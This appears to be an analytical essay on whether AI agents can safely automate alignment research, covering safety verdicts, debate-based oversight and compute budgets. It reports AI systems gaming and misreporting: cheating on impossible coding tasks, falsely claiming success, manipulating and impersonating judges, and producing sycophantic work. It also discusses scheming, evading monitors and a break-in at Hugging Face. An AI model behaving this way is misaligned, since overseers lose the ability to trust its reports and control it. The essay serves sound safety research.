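Running many trials also fails when there is no score to pick out the good ideas. The formula gives the chance that at least one idea is good, but the team still has to find it. If the team has a hundred proposals on how a future model might hide its intentions, and no experiment that would settle which is right, somebody must choose by reading them. That takes the judgement that running many trials was supposed to replace, and the experts in *TASTE* hardly agreed with one another until they had talked.

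Sometimes the team can turn part of such a question into a scorable task. The team with the prompt injection problem could collect attacks that its benchmark had missed and have agents build defences against some of them, keeping the rest for testing. Designing that measurement means choosing what matters, and the choice affects every trial that follows. Chen and colleagues gave agents a single benchmark to aim at, and running more agents on it would not have shown that it was too narrow.

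## From many findings to a verdict on safety

Eventually the company will ask the team whether a new model is safe to release, or to use as the next automated researcher. The team may have an audit score for deception, a few hundred smaller findings and one worrying transcript that nobody can reproduce. It has to combine these into a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely the model is to be dangerously misaligned. No program can score that judgement, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

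Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could fail at this point even if every agent is honest. They imagine people and many copies of a non-scheming model studying the next model and estimating the chance that it is scheming. They focus on the case in which the team fails to align the next model but believes it has succeeded.

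Their argument starts from the claim that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies. Working out what the proxies imply is hard to supervise, and agents' errors in this work will be harder to find than people's. Researchers also can't safely find these errors the way scientists in other fields do, by acting on a mistaken idea and seeing what goes wrong.

### Measuring alignment through proxies

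Researchers can give a model mathematics problems to make it better at mathematics, but they can't give it the chance to seize control of the company's computers to see whether it would. Safety researchers instead measure how honestly the model answers in staged situations, look for patterns in its internal activity, or experiment on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have some fault. Somebody then has to judge how much the result shows about the new model in real use.

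Agents make some of these judgements even when their task looks mechanical. An agent that searches for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test situation and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. If it treats every ambiguous transcript as harmless, the team will get a reassuringly low count of bad behaviour and may never learn that the agent's interpretation lowered it.

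Experiments can expose a bad proxy, though, as Chen and colleagues' audit did for the deception benchmarks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science in this respect, because an interpretation of one result usually predicts another that researchers can test.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. They doubt that methods tested on such models will keep working on models more capable than people. Their objection is therefore weaker when the team is judging a model slightly better than the last one than when it is judging a model far ahead of anything it has tested.

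### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Leike's case for automation relied on the premise that judging an idea is easier than having one. Whether that is true depends on what is being judged. If an agent reports that a training method lowers deception on new tests, a reviewer can check by running other new tests. But if the agent claims that the team's tests would have caught any dangerous tendency in the model, the reviewer has to look for a tendency the tests would miss, which takes about as much invention as designing the tests did. Failing to think of one doesn't establish that the tests are good, because the reviewer may just have run out of ideas.

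Checking is easier once somebody points to a particular gap. For example, a reviewer who is told that the tests never give the model access to its own training code can confirm this in an afternoon. So checking is much easier than inventing when the claim is that a flaw exists, but it may be no easier when the claim is that there are no flaws, and a favourable safety assessment depends heavily on there being no serious ones.

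Carlsmith similarly argues that people have a good record of evaluating research when they can run experiments or check a formal argument. Their record is much weaker in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where they think and argue but never see the answer. Carlsmith calls this second kind of work conceptual research and includes overall safety arguments in it.

Even so, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a team could build safe automated researchers, as good as top human experts, without major conceptual advances. Most of the work would be experimental. People would still have to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk, but they might manage that without much help from agents. This would suit a small team, which could give the experiments to agents and estimate the risk itself.

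### How science corrects its mistakes

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show how unreliable expert judgement can be. But physics recovered, because researchers kept testing and building on one another's ideas until the bad ones failed. Alignment research might progress in the same way despite many poor individual judgements.

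Bowkis and colleagues answer that this process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anybody finds the mistake. Charlie Griffin, a colleague at the institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). On most tasks, an agent can learn by trying something, observing the outcome and adjusting, but it can't safely learn to assess dangerous models this way, because that would mean deploying some of them and risking catastrophe.

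This is a strong point about models that could do catastrophic harm, but companies also release many models that couldn't. Before each release, the team could write down how often it expects the model to deceive users or get around its restrictions, and later compare the forecast with what happened. If its forecasts were too optimistic five times in a row, it would have good reason to distrust the sixth. But even with an excellent record, the team would still know little about a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to take control.

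### Errors in the agents' research

Human research also contains undetected errors, so the UK argument depends on having some reason to expect worse from agents, and Bowkis and colleagues give several. Companies train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer checking the statistics may never look at the file names.

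Large numbers of agents make it even harder to reach a verdict on safety. They can produce more papers than reviewers have time to read carefully, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Later, the agents might propose solutions based on arguments that no person can follow, though a team supervising agents no better than its own experts won't face that problem for some time.

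Reviewers already have some reason to distrust current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Many errors like these are fairly easy to catch, but the argument concerns the errors that reviewers miss.

One reply is that people face much the same problem without AI. The ten or twenty people on a safety team have read the same papers and probably share a few mistaken beliefs. Without agents, they would still have to give the company a verdict, based on far fewer experiments. Automation also makes it possible to check for errors in ways that human science can't. A team can have a program search every file for a known type of leak, or have a different company's model repeat a study from the beginning.

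This reply shows that unaided people are a poor standard, but not that agents would do better. More experiments help only if the team can tell how much they add to what it already knew.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose the team starts with even odds that a model is safe, and its agents write ten papers, each of which doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The chance that it is dangerous is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if all ten papers depend on the same assumption and together count as one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is about 33%.

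| How the ten papers are related | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Two groups of five, with one assumption per group | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| All share one assumption | 2 to 1 | 33% |

This can happen without a mistake in any single paper. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a trained model behaves like one of the many characters it learned to imitate from text. Every experiment might be sound, and every paper might state its own uncertainty correctly. The mistake is to combine the papers as though their errors were independent.

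The shared assumption matters even if the team thinks it is probably true. Suppose a safe model has an 80% chance of a favourable result in each paper and a dangerous one has a 40% chance, so that each favourable result doubles the odds that the model is safe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the shared assumption is wrong in a way that makes every paper favourable, whether or not the model is safe. If the team starts at even odds, the chance of danger after ten favourable papers is about 8%, some eighty times what it would be if the papers were independent. Ten favourable results out of ten should make the team a little suspicious anyway, since even a safe model would produce them only 11% of the time if the assumption were right.

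AI reviewers that share mistakes cause the same trouble. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models that voted on whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of their mistakes on the same answers. The paper's formula for the variance of the voted error implies that K judges are worth

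K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent judges. A hundred are worth just under two, and no number of them would be worth more than two.

Engineers who write safety arguments sometimes draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. The team could draw one too, but it will contain only the connections somebody has noticed. The team could also base its assessment on a few important papers, which would have simpler connections. But if an agent picks the papers, the team has to trust the agent's choice.

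The team could instead give less weight to everything the agents produce. If each paper multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, ten papers multiply them by about 2.6. This protects the team from overconfidence, but ten papers would provide little more evidence than one trustworthy paper, so the team would lose much of the gain from having so many agents.

### Plausible research that doesn't work

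The UK argument is mostly about how a team judges a model. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a related objection about the solutions the team adopts. He argues that scheming by the first very capable AI systems is a fairly small part of the risk, and that the larger danger is "slop" from these systems, work that looks fine at first glance and is worthless. In his scenario, a company's alignment team asks such a system how to align a superintelligence, gets a convincing answer and uses it. Nobody finds out that the answer was wrong until the superintelligence exists.

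The AI system might be sycophantic and come up with clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. It might give subtly flawed reassurances when a researcher asks it to attack its own proposal. Or somebody might examine the system, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and take this as a sign that its research must be right.

A commenter asked whether people could trust the system's alignment research if the team also saw it solving problems with checkable answers, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth replied that the same system could make real breakthroughs elsewhere and still produce slop in alignment. When evaluators have predictable biases, training rewards work that appeals to those biases, sometimes more than it rewards correct answers.

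The evidence from 2026 partly supports this prediction. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents did much better on computer-checked proofs than on the open-ended papers. But Chen and colleagues' agents did good alignment research when a program could score it, so the evidence supports the prediction better for work that nobody can check than for alignment research in general.

Shlegeris, who works on the kind of safety measures Wentworth was criticising, replied that preventing early AI systems from sabotaging research still looked well worth doing. Wentworth later wrote that they had worked out where they disagreed, which was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not settled the question.

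Another commenter suggested, more modestly, that automated researchers might produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, so that people become more cautious. The team would then only have to recognise a demonstration that the company doesn't have a solution to alignment, which is much easier to check than a proposed solution.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

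So far the reviewers have mostly examined the research itself. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which means judging work by how someone produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. Most people combine the two. When a colleague hands in an analysis, a researcher checks some of it and trusts the rest because they know the colleague is competent and was honestly trying to get it right.

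Reviewers already have a lot of evidence about how people do research. They have less about how agents do it, so they have to check agents' output more thoroughly to be equally confident in it. This partly answers the claim that a field able to judge human research must also be able to judge AI research.

Evidence about an agent's process can come from its behaviour on tasks where people can check the answers, or from research into the model's internals. A scheming agent could distort the behavioural evidence and perhaps the internal evidence, but a premise of the UK argument is that there is no scheming. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to handle tasks that are hard to supervise. A team could train agents on tasks it can check and rely on their good work carrying over to the rest, or it could improve people's ability to judge the output.

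### Training on tasks that people can check

Suppose the team wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The team can't easily grade such designs, but it can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known. An agent that became very good at this might have learned what makes models behave honestly, and might then design better experiments.

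The agent might also have learned only how models behave in those particular tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, so will anything the agent builds on them. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether the agent's skills carry over to the real task. One is to predict it from a theory of generalisation, but nobody has a theory good enough. The other is to judge the agent's performance on the real task, which the team already couldn't do.

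A team could build practice cases with known answers from research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. It could give the agent the early notes and code, then compare the agent's conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. This would let the team check some fuzzy judgements, but only on questions that people have settled.

Carlsmith also suggests training a model to imitate one excellent researcher so closely that people would trust it wherever they would trust that researcher. It is unclear whether this would work, and perhaps no researcher has written enough to train such a model.

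The results so far are not encouraging. One of Wen and colleagues' methods didn't carry over even from chat to coding, and general ability hardly helped Baig and colleagues' models judge safety proposals. But neither experiment tried to train research judgement on a closely related task.

### Debate and decomposition

Scalable oversight means helping people, often by using other AI systems, to judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. In decomposition, a team splits a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer and then combines the answers. In debate, which Irving, who co-wrote the UK argument, proposed with two colleagues in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Each debater has a reason to find the flaws in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on checking specific flaws, which is easier than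 finding them.

In theory, if a debate can run for enough rounds, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from this that people could supervise AI systems that solve such problems. The result shows how to certify a correct answer, but not how to train a model to find one.

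The best recent evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

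Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because a team without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the method needed careful adjustment. In early trials the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They haven't tested the method on fuzzy tasks.

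Debate can also help without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on coding and logic problems with five pairs of models, each with a weaker model judging a stronger one. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic joined. Most of the benefit came from one independent criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

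Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but guessing would be right half the time, and a company shouldn't deploy a dangerous model based on the verdict of a judge who is right 58% or even 65% of the time.

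Judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. AI judges can be worse. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models rated answers with and without an explanation. They accepted more than a third of the answers they had called definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty.

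Safety assessments bring two further difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a model organism shows about the new model. The second difficulty is that nobody has a good method for combining the answers. Debate suits a deductive argument, in which one broken step defeats the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. Two debaters could agree about each of the ten papers, and the judge could still count them as ten independent pieces of evidence when together they were only as strong as one.

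### What a team of twenty could do

Twenty people can't wait for these problems to be solved, but they can organise their evidence so that fewer of the problems matter. They could write the verdict themselves and base it on about a dozen claims. Checking a dozen claims at 16 hours each would take 192 of the team's 400 weekly review hours. The team could spend the rest looking for assumptions that the claims share. Each claim would come with a list of the datasets, methods and theories it depends on, and the team would have agents try to refute any that several claims had in common.

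Agents could also help condense the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed, so people would have much less to read. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. Agents could use the accuracy of these predictions as a score for improving the summary. If the original research is mistaken, though, a good summary will repeat its mistakes.

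Every claim should get one independent critique before a person judges it. The team would first have to test, on cases where the answer is already known, whether the critic performs better than the team's own reviewers and whether those reviewers check the critic's objections.

The team should also measure how often its reviewers miss errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for human checking, but only to users who can supply the rate at which a check passes a false claim and the rate at which a person carries out the check incorrectly. The team could roughly estimate how often reviewers miss errors by having an agent hide some in a set of findings. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, they are missing about a quarter, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones an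 agent makes by accident.

With all this in place, the team still couldn't honestly tell the company that the chance of danger was 0.1%. Four lines of evidence that share no assumptions, each doubling the odds of safety, would lower that chance only from 50% to about 6%. Four such lines would be harder to produce than a hundred papers, so when the team plans its agents' work, it should value a new method more than another experiment with an old one.

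The team can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. If an agent finds a situation in which the model reliably deceives its developers, anyone at the company can rerun the test and understand the result without weighing hundreds of papers. A sensible team would therefore have many of its agents look for such cases. If they find none, the team should report that as weak evidence of safety and describe where they looked.

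## How much computing power and model access the team would get

An automated researcher needs processors to run its experiments and to run the language model that reads, reasons and writes code. The team also needs access to the company's strongest models, including unreleased versions. A team can have one of these resources without the others. For example, a company might let every employee run as many agents as they like but reserve its training processors for the next product. The safety team's agents could then write a lot of code but test very little of it.

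### Rules of thumb for a share

Greenblatt says only that the Plan D team would have limited computing power. Shlegeris, who developed many of the ideas in *Ten people on the inside* in conversation with Greenblatt, sometimes imagined the ten staff having 3% of the company's computing power.

People who discussed the essay started from headcount. Ten people in a company with about 1,000 researchers are 1% of the research staff, so they might expect 1% of the computing power. The participant who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate thought the team could get more, because managers would see several reasons to do some of its projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models or fine-tuning a model to give better forecasts and advice.

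Shah also started at 1% but went down to perhaps 0.3%. A safety team doesn't do the research that needs the most processors, and its work is presumably less useful to the company than other researchers' work, or those researchers would already be doing it. Shah didn't think the exact number mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Another participant thought 3% was implausibly generous, and suggested converting it into dollars and asking whether a reckless company would spend that much on a topic it didn't care about.

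A share based on headcount is easy to defend, since a manager who gives safety staff less per person than everyone else has to explain why. But it ties computing power to the number of people, and the proposal aims to use computing power in place of people. If every team gets agents in proportion to its staff, the team of ten will still do about 1% of the company's research. The share also shrinks when people leave. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly capable future systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Under a headcount rule, the group would also have lost nearly half of its processors.

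The team's usefulness to the company is probably a better predictor of its share of computing power in a race. This can favour the team, because safety research sometimes improves the product. Goldman notes that researchers concerned with future systems found some of the most effective ways to stop current chatbots from writing malware or helping with weapons. But the company then has a say in what the team studies. Work on prompt injections will get processors because customers notice when one succeeds, whereas they have no reason to ask whether a model would sabotage research on its successor.

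### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, within the range of ten to thirty. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be provided over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to this.

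The team instead got a much smaller amount in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors, called "flex" capacity, between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. One of the sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of later reporting by the *New Yorker*, the team's actual share was 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

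Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new one, and 5% is 0.5%. A team that gets a promise like this should ask for a percentage of the current total, a schedule, a minimum standard of hardware and a named person who can approve extra requests.

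Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of processors from the beginning. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

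This is one team at one company, and the events are more than two years old. But even with a co-founder in charge and a public commitment from the company, the team's reported share was only about what a headcount rule would give. A Plan D team would have neither advantage, so 3% looks optimistic.

### What companies disclose

No leading developer appears to publish the share of its computing power that goes to alignment research. The best public figures are for whole companies. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total presumably includes the cost of serving customers, and it doesn't list safety research separately.

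As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But this duty doesn't commit the company to any particular number of processors for alignment research.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the models it uses internally. OpenAI disclosed that the extra monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI pays for this itself, but it didn't disclose what share of its total computing power the system monitors, so the figure can't be compared with the 20% it promised in 2023.

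The monitoring shows that a company in a race will spend heavily on safety when its leaders see an immediate threat. But the leaders chose this measure themselves, and it protects the company from its own models this year. A safety team would find it much harder to get the same resources for research on a danger the leaders don't expect soon.

### Competition for chips

A team with money may still be unable to get processors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. That turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The company had also committed to $895.4 billion of computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company wasn't short of cash, since it still had $131 billion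 of the $141 billion it had raised.

When an internal team runs an experiment, it uses chips that the company could have used for something else, such as serving paying customers at a busy time. After a bad quarter, like the one described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a manager may also have less patience for research without an obvious return.

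The capabilities researchers also want processors for their own agents. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If other companies think the same way, the safety team will be asking for agents and processors when the company considers them most valuable for improving AI.

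Some safety work can run on spare capacity. In the ten-failures experiment, Chen and colleagues started a fresh session for each new method and stored what an agent had learned in a file. Training took about 30 minutes. If the company suddenly needed the processors back, a team working this way would lose at most half an hour of work, so it could use them overnight or between larger jobs. Older chips may also be good enough for small models. Neither spare capacity nor older chips would help much with a large model that needs hundreds of processors at once for a week.

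A pause in frontier training might also free some chips. The Next Web reported that OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold.

### What an agent-hour costs

Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours in their weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026, or roughly $22 an hour. This covered both the agents' use of Claude and the processors for their experiments. In August, Chen and colleagues reported that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use alone, compared with $150 an hour for their human researchers. If the April agents also used about $4 of Claude an hour, the other $18 went on experiments. This split is rough because the two teams used different models, but it suggests that experiments can cost several times as much as the agents that design them.

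By the August figures, a human researcher who spent all eight permitted hours developing an idea for a single project cost $1,200. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model use and could try dozens of methods in that time. The $960 doesn't include the processors the agents needed to train the models, but testing the human ideas also took processors.

With $10 million a year, a team could buy about 455,000 agent-hours at $22 an hour. That is 227 working years of 2,000 hours, or enough to run 52 agents day and night for a year. The same number of hours from people at $150 an hour would cost $68 million, excluding the cost of experiments. However, an hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a good researcher's.

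In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent money on computing and infrastructure at a rate of $17.9 billion a year, or about $10 million every five hours. The next table applies the suggested shares to that rate. Anthropic isn't the company in Shlegeris's scenario, and its total presumably includes processors that no research team could have, so the table is only a guide to the scale.

| Share of computing | Dollars a year | Agent-hours at $22 | Agents running all year |
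|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $54 million | 2.4 million | 280 |
| 1% | $179 million | 8.1 million | 930 |
| 3% | $537 million | 24.4 million | 2,800 |
| 20% | $3.6 billion | 163 million | 18,600 |

Even under Shah's low estimate, the team could run 280 agents. Ten to thirty people couldn't read what that many agents produce, so whether the team gets 0.3% or 3% hardly matters if the experiments stay as small as the ones in April, but it matters a great deal if they are larger.

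### Cheap and expensive experiments

Alignment experiments need little computing power when they use small models, short training runs and quick tests. Chen and colleagues trained each method on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, and their safety benchmarks averaged around 200 test examples. At half an hour each, training all 1,601 methods would take about 800 processor-hours. Agents can use even less by testing the idea behind a method before starting a full run, as Wen and colleagues' agents did when left to organise their own work.

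Making a small change to a frontier model can also take fairly little computing power. Chen and colleagues limited Sonnet 5 to creating training data for the unfinished Opus 4.8, partly to keep each attempt quick. Sonnet 5's best solution used 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 for Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and over 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Each attempt still needed the hardware to train and test a frontier model, far more than a single H200.

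The week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters were much larger. Twelve agents with eight processors each used about 16,000 processor-hours per model, if the processors were busy throughout. At assumed prices of $3 per processor-hour and $4 per agent-hour, one search would cost around $56,000. A team with $10 million could afford that, but could run fewer than 180 such searches in a year.

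Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days are also expensive to study, because measuring them can take many long runs. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in 1% of three-day tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, the team needs about 300 runs, which take 21,600 agent-hours and cost $86,000 at $4 an hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has halved the rate to 0.5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, the team needs about 4,700 runs with the original model and another 4,700 with the fixed one, which together cost $2.7 million.

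A team with $10 million could make three such comparisons a year, far fewer than the hundreds of quick tests that agents ran in a weekend. It could save money by starting each run just before the point where the model tends to misbehave, or by looking for a milder fault that happens more often. Both methods depend on the results also applying to the real failure.

The most expensive experiments involve training a large model from scratch. For example, a team might want to know whether leaving certain texts out of the training data makes a model less likely to scheme. It can test this on small models, but they may not be capable of scheming in any interesting way. A full-scale test would need two frontier training runs that differ only in the data, and a company in a race is very unlikely to pay for the second. The team's best hope is to get its change into a run the company already plans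 to do, but then it would have no untreated model for comparison.

### When processors run out before people do

Whether computing power or staff time limits the team depends on how much computing each hour of human review requires. The 20 people have 400 hours of review time a week, or 20,800 a year, so with $10 million they can spend about $480 on computing for each hour of review. The team runs out of computing power first if the work costs more than that, and otherwise runs out of review time.

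| Work | Computing cost | Review time | Cost per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding from a run like Arcadia Impact's | $9 | 30 minutes | $18 |
| Best method from a week-long search on a larger model | $56,000 | 16 hours | $3,500 |
| Test of whether a fix halves a failure in 1% of three-day tasks | $2.7 million | 16 hours | $168,000 |

The first row assumes that five agents work for 16 hours at $22 an hour and produce 200 findings. For this work, the team has far more computing power than it can use, so a larger budget would achieve nothing. For the other two kinds of work, the team runs out of processors before it runs out of people. If it had $179 million, the 1% share in the earlier table, it could spend $8,600 per hour of review. It would then have too few people to follow up all the week-long searches it could run, but processors would still limit tests of rare failures.

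A team that mostly improves benchmark scores on small models should therefore ask for another colleague, while a team studying rare failures in long tasks should ask for processors. The second team could also shift some of its spare budget to fewer, larger experiments, for instance by having agents rerun the few most successful ones on larger models instead of running another thousand small ones.

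### Access to unreleased models

A safety team needs the company's newest model, both to run its research agents and to study. If its agents run on an older model, they will need more computing power to reach the same result. Sherburn measured efficiency doubling every three months. If that continued, a team limited to a model six months behind the newest would need about four times as many processors to get equally far on similar tasks. So a team with a generous budget could still fall behind the company's other researchers because its agents are worse.

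To study a model, the team would need more than the ability to send it prompts. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues' agents could search the strong model's internal activity because they had its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With only prompt access, a team couldn't do this or try out a new training recipe.

Unfinished versions of a model are particularly useful. A released model has already been through the company's alignment training, so if it behaves well in a test, the training may have removed a fault or only taught the model to hide it. With copies from before and after the training, the team can look for what changed. Sonnet 5's attempt to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 was possible only because researchers had access to it at Anthropic, which wanted the work done.

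There is much less public evidence about how companies divide access to models than about their spending. After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, described a new approach that gave more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on future ones, according to Kahn. This might favour a team that wants to examine the next release over one that wants to use the newest model for its own long-term research.

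Secrecy can limit the team's access to models even when nobody is hostile to safety. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one participant pointed out that in a company with isolated teams, safety staff might have to persuade somebody in each risky project to do an audit for them. Shah replied that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the company actively works on it. The ten might find out about a new model too late, rather than be refused access to it.

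Security monitoring is another obstacle, but after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a company should watch a hundred agents with tools running on its strongest unreleased model. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system covers all use of Astra, which was unreleased at the time, and all training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level. If the system raises an alarm that staff can't clear within about 30 minutes, the run stops. A safety team that deliberately provokes deception or escape attempts will probably set off many alarms, so it needs an arrangement with the security staff before it starts. Monitoring also adds 20% to the bill, which is only 80 cents on $4 an hour.

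### What outside researchers can supply

People outside the company can do much of the cheap work. The models that Chen and colleagues fixed in their main experiment, including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama, were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. A university group could rent a few processors, pay for agents by the hour and run a similar search. The whole weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000, the size of a small research grant.

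Shlegeris expects far more people worried about catastrophic risk to be outside the irresponsible company than inside it, and suggests that their roles depend on who is ahead. If one irresponsible company has a clear lead, more responsible companies that are behind should focus on safety research the leader could adopt. If several companies are about equally advanced, safety staff at an irresponsible one should focus on preventing a disaster there. They can leave research for general use to people elsewhere, because responsible companies will have comparable models to study.

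Results from open-weight models can be misleading about larger models. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but thought the same approaches might succeed on more capable ones. An outside group could therefore discard a good idea because its model was too weak for the idea to work. A method can also work on a small model but not a larger one, as with the weak-to-strong method that worked on a small open model but made no measurable difference to Sonnet 4.

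The ten insiders can test which outside results carry over to the company's own models. If outside groups tested 500 methods on open models and published the ten best with their code, the insiders would need to run only those ten on the newest internal model. This would save their scarce access for tests that nobody else can run. Participants in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* worried that a reckless company would distrust safety research from elsewhere, and might stop its own staff from publishing evidence of risk. Managers may find it harder to dismiss a failure that the team can reproduce on the model the company plans to release than one found in somebody else's small model.

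## Trusting AI systems to study systems like themselves

However many processors the team gets, it faces a circular problem because it relies on AI systems to learn whether it can rely on AI systems. Suppose its agents study the company's new model and report that the model is honest. Good agents would report this if the model were honest, but careless or dishonest agents might report it about any model, so the team can't tell from the report alone which kind of agents it has.

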